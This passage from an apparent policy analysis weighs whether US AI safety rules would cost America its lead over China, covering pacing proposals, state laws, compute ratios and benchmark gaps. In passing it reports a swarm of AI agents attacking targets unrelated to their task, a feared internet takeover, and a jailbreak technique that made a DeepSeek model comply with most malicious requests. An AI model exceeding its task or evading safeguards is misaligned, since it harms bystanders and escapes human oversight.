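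Anthropic's introduction warns of China "even overtaking America", but in the scenario itself China's models stay a little behind throughout. Things go wrong because Washington sells China too many chips and fails to stop the distillation, and safety rules play no part. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line after which one side has won for good. So although the paper describes a Chinese lead as among the greatest threats to a good outcome, it gives little support to the claim that regulation would cause a permanent one.

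Anthropic argues that a close race is bad for safety, because companies feel pressure to release models without proper precautions and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. A comfortable lead removes some of that pressure. Its paper also gives evidence that it matters who is ahead. Only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. When American government testers used a common trick for getting round a model's safeguards, one of DeepSeek's models complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

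Abiri and Anthropic both start from the fact that Chinese models stay close behind American ones despite a shortage of chips. Abiri concludes that know-how cannot be contained. Anthropic credits export controls with holding China back, and concludes that closing the remaining loopholes and stopping distillation would widen the gap. If Abiri is right, there will never be a large lead to use for safety, and the two cases for regulation undermine each other.

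### Spending part of the lead

Four months after that paper, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for American companies to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. First, he wrote, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. Second, a swarm of agents in the Hugging Face incident had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

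He had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. He now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels, if researchers used it well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

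1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access that its employees have, so that someone independent can check whether it is keeping its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever the others did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from their governments where competition law stands in the way.
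3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a possible law in November. He wants it to limit the speed of development as well as require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly better model to help develop the next one, and the government could block a dangerous model's release or even its use inside the company. Anthropic has since delayed its next big training run by six weeks and is testing a 14-day waiting period. Amodei still calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

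Amodei's answer to the objection about China is fairly brief. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises it in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, America has other ways to hold China back, must weigh the worry about China against the need for safety, and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. Amodei also supports three bills that would tighten export controls.

In May Anthropic estimated the American lead at "at least several months" and said it might reach 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the country acted on chips and distillation. But the slowdown proposed in the September essay would use up a year or two, starting now. If America is nine months ahead and a slowdown delays its reaching some critical level of AI by twelve months, China, at an unchanged pace, gets there three months before the United States. Amodei's assurance that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice the American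 lead can be true only if China slows down too, or if the lead grows first.

China might slow down without agreeing to. Tighter export controls would leave it with fewer chips. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that American limits would leave Chinese companies with weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. This makes the calculation less bleak for Amodei, but how much less depends on the share of Chinese progress that comes from copying, which neither the essays nor the May paper estimates.

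The paper and the essays also conflict more deeply. In May, the paper argued that America's advantage would compound because AI systems would help to build their successors. By September, such systems had become the main reason to slow down, and in November Amodei proposed a waiting period that would hold back that process. If America obeyed the rule, it would gain less from its extra chips than the paper expected. A defender of both positions could say that the evidence had changed over the summer, which is what Amodei says, and that a smaller lead is worth accepting to keep control of the systems. But Anthropic can't count on both the full benefit of self-improvement and the safety of limiting it.

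Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and is winning the AI race it wants to slow. A leading company could gain if everyone slows down together, and cheaper Chinese models compete with Anthropic's own. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern may be genuine and objects mainly to letting the industry regulate itself. The November essay partly addresses that objection because it calls for legal duties, opposes a broad ban on state laws, and would leave companies liable for harm even when they had followed the rules.

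Bauschard (2026) objects in *The Race to What?* that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Amodei does not explain which capabilities China would lead in, how large the lead would have to be, or how a slightly better model would outweigh manufacturing, energy and alliances. Bauschard also questions the assumption that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh them.

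### A slowdown that needs China

The AI Futures Project wants to go much further than Amodei because it thinks making AI safe will take much longer. Lifland (2026) argues in the group's reply to the November essay, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, that getting the risk very low would need many years of slowdown. America's lead is much shorter than that, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. The group's modelling suggests that a 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

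This is not because the group thinks China is strong. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* expected Chinese chipmakers to be still catching up in 2027 and 2028, the years it saw as crucial. It accepts most of what Parrack says about compute and still finds the lead too short. If researchers need ten years to learn how to control superintelligent AI, it hardly matters whether the United States is six months ahead or two years. (The ten years is only an illustration, since Lifland gives no exact number.)

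Lifland thinks the United States should stop AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to pursue superintelligence regardless, the United States should resume, going as slowly as it could "without losing to China" while trying to slow China down.

That last condition is a concession to the other side, because the fallback works only if the United States still has a lead when the talks break down. The pause before the talks must therefore not use up the whole lead, and a rival that wanted to gain ground could stretch out the negotiations. Lifland accepts that losing to China would be bad, and that an American pause would eventually lead to that if China refused to join, but rejects the idea that going first is pointless. The best evidence for the plan would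 be signs that China wanted a deal, or that an American pause would make one more likely.

Lifland and Amodei also disagree about what a law should limit. Amodei would block models that reach certain capability levels without good enough safeguards. Lifland prefers caps on the compute that companies use for AI research, which is also Parrack's example of pacing. A regulator can count chips more easily than it can judge whether a model is safe, and officials and companies are bound to argue about a model's safety. Lifland still accepts that the government needs the power to block a model, since otherwise it would have to trust companies to judge their own products.

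Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also draw on international relations to argue that a race to superintelligence exposes the United States to three dangers. It could lose the race, it could set off a war, because a state that expects its rival to gain an overwhelming advantage may strike first, and whoever wins could lose control of the AI. Only the last danger is new, and it changes the comparison that supporters of the strong claim rely on. If the winner cannot control what it builds, racing does not replace a permanent Chinese advantage with an American one.

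Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would let America "cash in" part of it for safety when the dangerous moment came. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would do nothing while America reached superintelligence, and would then accept terms or could be disarmed without intolerable harm. It also assumes that an American government would choose to use the lead for safety, and they see little sign of that from the Trump administration. The objection about the government applies to Amodei's argument too. So far, nobody has decided to use the country's lead this way, though Anthropic is using up some of its own lead over its competitors.

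The three philosophers and political theorists are more doubtful than Lifland about a formal limit. They question whether anyone could verify it and whether states would accept the monitoring it would need. Even a limit that worked might not last, since better algorithms would eventually let people build superintelligence on ordinary hardware. They put more hope in safety research that countries do jointly, or that one country does alone and then shares. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because neither country wanted the other to have an accident.

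If American researchers use a slowdown to learn how to control advanced AI, and publish what they learn, their work still has value even if China builds superintelligence first. A Chinese superintelligence that obeyed its makers might be terrible for the United States, but it would probably be better than one that obeyed nobody. Aschenbrenner would not be reassured, since he feared that an authoritarian state with obedient superintelligence could make its rule permanent. The benefit also depends on Chinese developers adopting the methods, which they might not do if the methods slowed them down.

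### The questions of fact that divide them

Values account for part of this dispute, such as how much worse a Chinese lead would be than an American accident. But most of it comes down to a few questions that evidence could at least narrow:

- How much time would a particular rule cost? Abiri expects little delay from well-designed rules. Supporters of the claim expect enough to use up the lead, and Lifland wants rules that delay AI a great deal.
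- Does compute or know-how decide how close China stays? Abiri's case depends on know-how spreading whatever governments do, while Parrack and Anthropic rely on chips.
- How much of China's progress depends on American progress? The more Chinese developers copy, the less the United States loses by slowing down.
- How long would it take to make very advanced AI safe? Amodei hopes that a year or two would help greatly, and Lifland thinks that very low risk would need many more.
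- Could a country that had fallen behind still catch up once AI systems did most of the research? Parrack's figures suggest that the United States could, if the Chinese models were not much better. The strong claim needs the answer to be no.
- What could a government do with a lead of six months or a year? Abiri's exception and Anthropic's fears both turn on this.
- Would China slow down, and could anyone check? Lifland's first choice fails without a workable agreement, and both he and Amodei would then have to fall back on holding China back by other means.

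## How much safety rules would slow American developers

Current U.S. safety laws probably delay the leading AI developers by a few days at most. Rules that made developers wait for permission or directly limited research could delay them by months, but no American law does either yet.

The delay depends mainly on which activity a rule holds up. Researchers can keep working while colleagues write a safety report. A review before release delays sales, but the company can already use the model to help build the next one. A limit on research delays the next model.

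### Disclosure, testing and audits

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's similar RAISE Act follows on 1 January 2027, according to the accounting firm KPMG. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York, but none of these rules requires them to stop work. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists maximum fines of $1 million per violation in California and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

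Trump's complaint about 50 different rulebooks doesn't fit the California and New York laws very well. New York amended its act in March 2026 to bring it close to California's, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP, so a company can reuse much of its paperwork. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a consensus is emerging around published safety frameworks.

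California chose a disclosure law because AI changes too fast for lawmakers to know which detailed rules would work. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. They also note that AI made striking advances in mathematics and coding in the year after the law passed. That is only weak evidence that the law does little to slow developers, because nobody knows how fast AI would have advanced without it.

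OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the Hugging Face incident, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company may have been trying to repair its reputation, but it is unlikely to have asked for a stronger version of a law that was making it lose the race. *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

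Disclosure is a small burden partly because the leading companies already did much of what these laws require. *Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation*, a list of open questions from 2023, points out that a rule matching what developers already do doesn't slow them, but doesn't make them much safer either. Its main benefit is to bring less careful companies up to the same level and stop the careful ones from slipping.

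Safety rules could make testing before release take longer. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required safety testing, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down quickly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) says that California still sets no standard that a frontier model must meet before release. But in September 2026, Newsom asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory outside verification and kill switches.

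The European Union has gone further by empowering the European Commission, since 2 August 2026, to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. How long such powers delay a release will depend on whether officials test the model during development or only once it is ready to sell.

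Illinois passed the first state frontier AI law to require outside audits, which large developers must undergo every year. An annual check on whether a company follows its own rules need not delay any particular model's release. If a law instead required an auditor's approval before each release, companies might have to wait if there were too few qualified auditors. California is still building up its supply of auditors and has until May 2027 to set the criteria for a voluntary scheme.

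### What a 1 per cent cost is worth in time

In late 2025, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal bill. Their most expensive requirement was testing whether a model could hack critical infrastructure or help someone make a biological weapon.

Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already did similar tests, and Alexander guessed their annual budgets at $5 million and $15 million. He rounded the total up to $25 million because companies pay higher salaries. He then guessed that training OpenAI's GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most a thousandth to the cost. People at AI companies told him that most of the cost would come from complexity, staff and delay, and suggested a figure ten times higher, which is how he reached 1 per cent. He allowed perhaps another 1 per cent for the next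 round of rules.

Almost every step of this estimate is rough. Alexander guessed both the testing budgets and the training cost, and the tenfold increase rests on conversations with people he doesn't name. If the training run cost $2.5 billion instead of $25 billion, the same method would give 10 per cent. The method also treats delay as an expense, but a company can't always make up lost time by spending more. It can hire more testers, but a bigger budget may not help if every model has to wait three weeks for a result.

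Still, if the 2 per cent figure is right, the rules would delay developers very little. Suppose the compute used to train frontier models grows fourfold a year. A company whose training costs rise by 2 per cent can afford about 2 per cent less compute, and at that growth rate it makes up the difference in log(1.02)/log(4) of a year, or about five days. The company stays about five days behind where it would otherwise have been, rather than falling further behind each year.

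Alexander's own rule of thumb supports that growth rate. He equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years, which implies that compute grows between about 3.2-fold and tenfold a year. Over that range, the approximate delays are:

| Rise in the cost of training | If compute grows 3.2-fold a year | If fourfold | If tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per cent | 6 days | 5 days | 3 days |
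| 10 per cent | 30 days | 25 days | 15 days |
| 100 per cent | 220 days | 180 days | 110 days |

Alexander grants that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, and that there might eventually be ten such rules. Ten rules that each added 10 per cent would double the cost of training. At fourfold annual growth, that would set developers back about six months, which is the low end of Sacks's estimate of the whole American lead. So the bills Alexander looked at seem harmless to the lead, but enough similar ones might not be.

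His main comparison is with selling advanced chips to China. He relies on a think tank, the Institute for Progress, for projections of how much compute each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if Washington allowed direct sales, about twice as much.

If training compute grows fourfold a year, a fall in the American lead in new chips from tenfold to twofold is equivalent to losing about 14 months, and a fall from thirtyfold to twofold about 23 months. The conversion is crude, because the new chips a country gets in a year are not the same as the compute used in a training run. But it would have to overstate the loss by a factor of about 80 for the safety rules to matter more than the chips. Washington has since loosened some of its chip export controls.

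Supporters of chip sales argue that Chinese companies will have less reason to make their own chips if they can buy American ones. Alexander answers that China wants to be self-sufficient whatever it can buy, and has repeatedly copied the technology that foreigners sold it. Supporters also argue that scarcity makes Chinese engineers more efficient. Abiri, who isn't defending chip sales, agrees that limited hardware pushed Chinese developers towards more efficient methods. Alexander replies that Chinese models are no more efficient in their use of compute than American ones. He adds that if scarcity did help, very strict safety rules ought to help American developers in the same way.

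Some supporters also fear that too large an American lead would alarm China into trying much harder. That could be true, but anyone who believes it can't also object to safety rules because they might shrink the lead. These versions of the arguments come from an opponent, and Nvidia's chief executive would probably put more weight on keeping the world's developers on American hardware.

### Licences, speed limits and pauses

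A licensing system would make developers wait for a regulator's approval. The United States has never licensed AI models, so the closest comparisons are the reviews Abiri describes, which ranged from a few weeks for most leading Chinese models to almost ten months for American drugs. A licence to begin training would be a more serious obstacle than a licence to sell, because it could also delay research.

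New York legislators introduced a bill at the end of October 2026 that could directly limit the pace of AI progress. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that it would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier models over three years. State officials could restrict the compute those companies use for training and automated AI research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks. State-licensed examiners would check the companies' safety claims, and the companies would report every quarter how much of their research was done by AI.

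How much the bill slowed developers would depend on how tight a limit officials set. If research speed rises with the square root of computing power, a rule that fits Parrack's estimates, a company that had to halve its research compute would work about 29 per cent more slowly. It would lose three and a half months of progress for every year the limit lasted.

Lifland and the AI Futures Project have modelled a waiting period before a company may use a new model for AI research. A 14-day wait throughout takeoff would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei has proposed for legislation, would delay white-collar automation by three and a half to five months. That estimate assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement in a model, which Lifland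 calls generous. The figures are medians, and the group is very uncertain about them.

In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data.) According to the same AI Futures Project model, this delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

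The two numbers differ so much because Anthropic didn't stop the rest of its research. During those six weeks, its researchers can still run smaller experiments and improve their methods, with help from the models they already have. When the big run starts, it should therefore produce a better model than it would have in November. The next model arrives six weeks late, but it is enough of an improvement to make up for most of the delay. A 14-day waiting period slows progress more, even though it is much shorter, because researchers can't use each new model to help develop the next one until the wait is over.

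So a legislator who weighed a six-week training delay against a lead of six to nine months would greatly exaggerate the danger. But the estimate comes from a single group's model of a process that nobody has yet observed. That group also wants a much longer slowdown, so it has some reason to find short ones ineffective.

A full pause on research would have no such offset, and would delay progress by about a day for every day it lasted. Developers might make up a little of that time afterwards, because chip factories would presumably have kept working.

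### Small firms, Europe and the users of AI

Rinehart (2025) argued in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that complying with AI rules could cost billions of dollars across the American economy. Small firms usually suffer most, because a compliance department costs them a larger share of their income. Abiri notes that after the Dodd-Frank Act, 90 per cent of small banks reported higher compliance costs, and many stopped offering some mortgages and credit lines.

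That is a good reason to exempt small firms, and frontier laws mostly do. A company at the threshold of New York's new bill spends about $330 million a year on frontier models, so $25 million of testing would be 7.5 per cent of that budget. That burden might discourage a new competitor, but the same testing would barely affect the companies that now hold the American lead, because they spend far more.

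European rules have delayed some launches. Google released its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, almost four months after the United States and Britain, once it had dealt with questions from Ireland's privacy regulator. Google presumably lost some business, but its developers could keep improving the chatbot in the meantime. Such a delay would slow progress at the frontier only if the lost sales were large enough to reduce what a company could spend on research.

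Alexander worries more about rules on the people who use AI. Under Colorado's AI Act of 2024, any school, hospital or business that used AI to make important decisions would have had to assess the AI for discrimination every year, tell the people affected, and let them appeal. He thinks that some organisations would have given up on AI altogether, and that America's advantage in compute couldn't make up for this. If China's best chance is to adopt slightly weaker AI faster, rules that slow American adoption might help China more than rules on training do.

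But Colorado's law never came into force. In April 2026, a federal court blocked enforcement of the law, which was due to start on 30 June (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). In May, the state replaced it with a narrower law about notice, documentation and consumers' rights. The new law starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

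Europe has also given businesses more time to comply with its rules on high-risk uses of AI, through a July 2026 law described in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new deadlines are December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

As a result, nobody can yet measure how much either set of rules would slow adoption. Both retreats are also evidence against the fear that AI rules only get heavier, since legislators dropped or postponed these rules before they had done much harm and without waiting for China to take the lead.

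### Whether good rules speed innovation

Abiri argues that well-designed rules can make an industry more inventive. The best-known version of this idea is the Porter hypothesis, which the economist Michael Porter proposed for environmental standards. It holds that a good standard pushes companies to innovate, and that the gains can more than cover the cost of complying. Abiri cites a meta-analysis of 58 studies in its support. California's zero-emission vehicle mandate, for example, helped create the market in which Tesla grew.

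This is hard to apply to AI because rules mostly encourage innovation in whatever they demand. Emissions rules, for example, led to cleaner cars. AI safety rules might similarly lead to better ways of testing and controlling models, which would be valuable but wouldn't necessarily make the models improve faster. A review of environmental rules by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato, which Abiri also cites, found that the rules generally had small effects on competitiveness. That is better evidence that rules do little harm than that they speed up progress.

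Abiri's evidence from areas closer to AI is weak. IBM reported that data standards cut its clearance time for outside data by 58 per cent, but this is one company's account of its own process. Investors asked for clearer regulation in a survey, but it was about digital assets, such as cryptocurrencies. A modelling study found that minimal regulation was never best for consumer welfare, but that is little evidence about the speed of research.

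Alexander has a better reason to think that safety rules might leave the United States further ahead. Governments tend to overreact after a disaster, so a light rule that prevents one could also prevent a much more restrictive rule later. In a mild example from New York, the sponsors of the RAISE Act 2.0 justified its limits on compute by pointing to recent incidents with AI systems. The original act required only transparency and incident reports.

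### Rules that would slow China more

Some safety rules could even widen the American lead. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect the weights, or trained parameters, of unreleased models, and Alexander called it the strictest existing cybersecurity regulation for AI. But requiring developers to describe their security is weaker than requiring them to have it. Strict protection would also hinder a company's own researchers, who would have to work around it.

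Tracking chips might help more. Many safety advocates want advanced chips to report their location, partly so that governments could one day verify an international pause. The same technology would make smuggling much harder. By the Institute for Progress's figures, ending smuggling altogether would raise the American advantage in new compute from tenfold to 31-fold. If compute grows fourfold a year, that would add almost ten months to the American lead, while the safety rules Alexander costed would slow American developers by about five days. No tracking system would stop all smuggling, but one that stopped a small fraction of it could still more than offset that delay.

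Limits on publishing research and sharing model weights would also slow foreign developers more than American ones, according to *Cruxes*. It recommends combining these limits with rules that don't affect speed, such as incident reporting and clearer liability, and avoiding rules that slow the leading American companies much. That advice would change if foreign developers were further behind, or American ones less safe, than it assumes. However, a limit on sharing weights would keep American companies out of the open-weight market.

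## How far behind China is and what keeps it there

Whether a delay of a few weeks or months matters depends on how far ahead the United States is. On most broad tests, the best publicly available Chinese models are four to eight months behind the best American ones. Estimates for 2026 range from about six weeks to almost a year, mainly because researchers use different tests and compare different models. The American lead in compute is much larger, and a pause in research would not necessarily shrink it.

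### The main measurements

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, has the longest record of the gap. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has been American. Up to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Epoch's method comes from the study of exams. If many pupils have answered different sets of questions, a statistician can work out both each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty. Epoch treats models as the pupils and tests as the questions, so it can compare two models that have not taken all the same tests. The method also relies less on anyone's opinion of how much each test should count.

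In a later analysis, Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers keep the parameters private. In April, for example, the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored just under 152. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored about 153. China may have got closer, but the four-month figure doesn't directly measure its gap, because Chinese companies also sell closed models. Epoch's uncertainty range for K2.6's score is also wide, from 148 to 159, so a difference of a month or two between estimates of the gap means little.

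The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), uses a similar method but runs the tests itself. In April it gave DeepSeek's V4 Pro nine tests in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning. It concluded that V4 was about as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own test results made V4 look as good as American models that were only two months old. But the company acknowledged a gap of three to six months when it released V4, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*.

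CAISI's results for V4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 varied a great deal from test to test:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing faults in software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
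| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

V4 came close on public tests of mathematics, science and software. It was far behind on PortBench, which CAISI keeps secret, and on ARC-AGI-2, whose questions few outsiders have seen. Developers can deliberately prepare a model for a public test, or the questions can end up in its training data by accident. Some public tests have also become too easy to show differences between the best models. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look worst.

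Eight months made a large difference in capability. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, and GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it more than nine times out of ten.

### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's next big model, Kimi K3, restarted the argument about whether China had caught up. Moonshot announced it in July 2026 with results from 35 tests. K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the list included no tests of cybersecurity, biology or long documents, and no serious tests of mathematics.

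The same blogger measured K3's lag on two indexes. K3 was about six weeks behind on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch's score, which scaling01 calculated from the first results. Artificial Analysis gives 58 per cent of its index to short coding problems and to tasks in which a model acts as an agent, and K3 is good at both. Scaling01's view that this index measures everyday usefulness rather than general ability seems fair, and most customers pay for usefulness.

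Secret tests do not always show a large gap, however. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reports on one that covers office work, in which models produce spreadsheets and presentations from large collections of files. K3 came second, with 1543 points to Fable 5's 1574. But it took almost an hour per task and cost more to run than Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8. A high running cost is a bigger handicap for a country short of chips.

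K3 did much worse at hacking. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers had models attack a simulated company network. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. The testers also had models try to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best models were able to run any code in about half the cases, and K3 in none.

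A country can be only a few months behind and still lack an important ability that the leader gained in those months. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, found that the best open-weight models before K3 were four to seven months behind at hacking, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. That estimate came from matching them with American models from November 2025 and February 2026. In April, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability the institute had ever recorded, so the estimate doesn't show how long China would take to repeat them.

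Moonshot announced an improved version, K3.1 Pro, on 23 October. Franzen's *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) reported that it overtook OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's index. Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* ranked it fourth of 215 models. By early December it was 11 or 12 points behind the top closed models on the same index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

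Estimates of K3.1 Pro's lag in months also differ. EconoTimes reported that it had reached the level of an American model within 93 days on another ranking, the Progress Index. On Epoch's index it scored 162, which GPT-5.5 Pro had passed exactly six months earlier. A reader made that comparison in a reply to *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) on the forum LessWrong. Abu Baker cites the Institute for Progress's *How to Increase America's AI Lead over China* as evidence that Chinese models are more than one to three months behind.

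The American lead is more informative when measured in months than as a percentage. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put it at 2.7 per cent in user ratings, which come from people choosing the better of two models' answers. These ratings have no natural zero, so a percentage difference means little. If the leading model had 1,500 points, 2.7 per cent would be about 40 points, and on the usual scale people would prefer its answer about 56 per cent of the time. Models this close in ordinary conversation can still differ greatly on difficult work.

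### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public comparisons leave out models that developers have finished but not released. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, though perhaps in an earlier version. Selected partners got it on 7 April, but the public had no model of roughly that strength until Anthropic released Fable 5 in June. Comparisons of public models therefore missed the best American one for about three and a half months. They also missed another model when OpenAI cancelled its release in September. American companies do more safety testing before release than Chinese ones, and scaling01 guesses that this could add a month to the true gap.

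Carlos Perez, of the security company TrustedSec, told The Cipher Brief that China also has models it has not made public, so outsiders can't be sure what those models can do. In May, Anthropic reported that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping more of their best models closed. But American companies probably have more unreleased models, because they have more compute to train them.

Most estimates of the gap measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese models are now. Scaling01 instead estimated how long China would need to match Mythos Preview, the best American model today. If the two fastest-improving Chinese developers stayed on trend, they would match it between eight and nine months after its launch. China as a whole would take 11 months on its trend. These figures are longer than most backward-looking estimates because American models had just made a large jump.

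The forward-looking figure is the relevant one for a pause, because it estimates how long China would take to reach the point where America stopped. It is a forecast, so it is less certain, but events since then are consistent with it. K3.1 Pro seems to have been about level with GPT-5.5 Pro, which in Epoch's first test scored slightly below scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. (Epoch revises its scores as results come in, so K3.1 Pro's 162 can't be compared directly with scores from the summer.) China had therefore probably not matched Mythos Preview six and a half months after its launch, though the margins of error are wide enough that it might have.

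Sacks's estimate that China is six to nine months behind looks about right if it allows for unreleased models. The writer Dan Wang gave the same range in November, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Trump's claim that the United States leads "by a tremendous amount" is hard to defend for models but much easier for chips.

### The lead in chips

Parrack's estimate that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China is near the middle of the range. In May 2025, RAND put the American share at 77 per cent and the Chinese share at 12 per cent, or a little over six to one. Wang's figure is seven to one. Anthropic cites a study that expects about 11 to one if Washington tightens its restrictions. Nobody can count the chips exactly, especially the smuggled ones.

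A nine-to-one ratio is a lead of several years. If China's total doubled every year, it would take a little over three years to reach America's current total (log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2), and America would have added more by then.

China is unlikely to make up the difference with its own chips soon. One analysis of company plans, which Anthropic cites, forecast that Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. These figures don't compare Chinese with American supply, because Nvidia sells worldwide, though American developers can also use chips designed by Google and Amazon. Anthropic says Huawei's output is low because China can't buy the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits, and can't make enough of the very fast memory that AI chips need.

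Huawei's chips are also weaker than Nvidia's. The H200, which is well behind Nvidia's best products, has about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's 910C and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth, according to AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*. Huawei expects its chips to improve more slowly than Nvidia's.

CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China needs only enough chips in one place for one developer to match the Americans, so national chip totals may not be the right comparison. The paper judged that China could already equal a leading American training run of about 100,000 chips, and might keep pace for a while as those runs grew to 300,000 or 500,000. By 2030, though, a single frontier model might need millions of chips.

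There is little sign so far that China has concentrated its chips on the scale of the largest American sites. In November 2026 Epoch AI compared Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, with Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. Horinger had about 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity, a bigger gap than the gap between the two countries overall. A Chinese developer could still spread its training over several sites, or rent chips abroad.

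DeepSeek's experience suggests that Huawei's chips are more useful for running models than for training them. According to City Journal, DeepSeek had to delay a model after it struggled to get Huawei's training chips to work. In December 2026, DeepSeek announced that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. This is progress and could free DeepSeek's Nvidia chips for training, but it does not show that Huawei can make enough chips for a frontier training run.

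### Export controls, sales and smuggling

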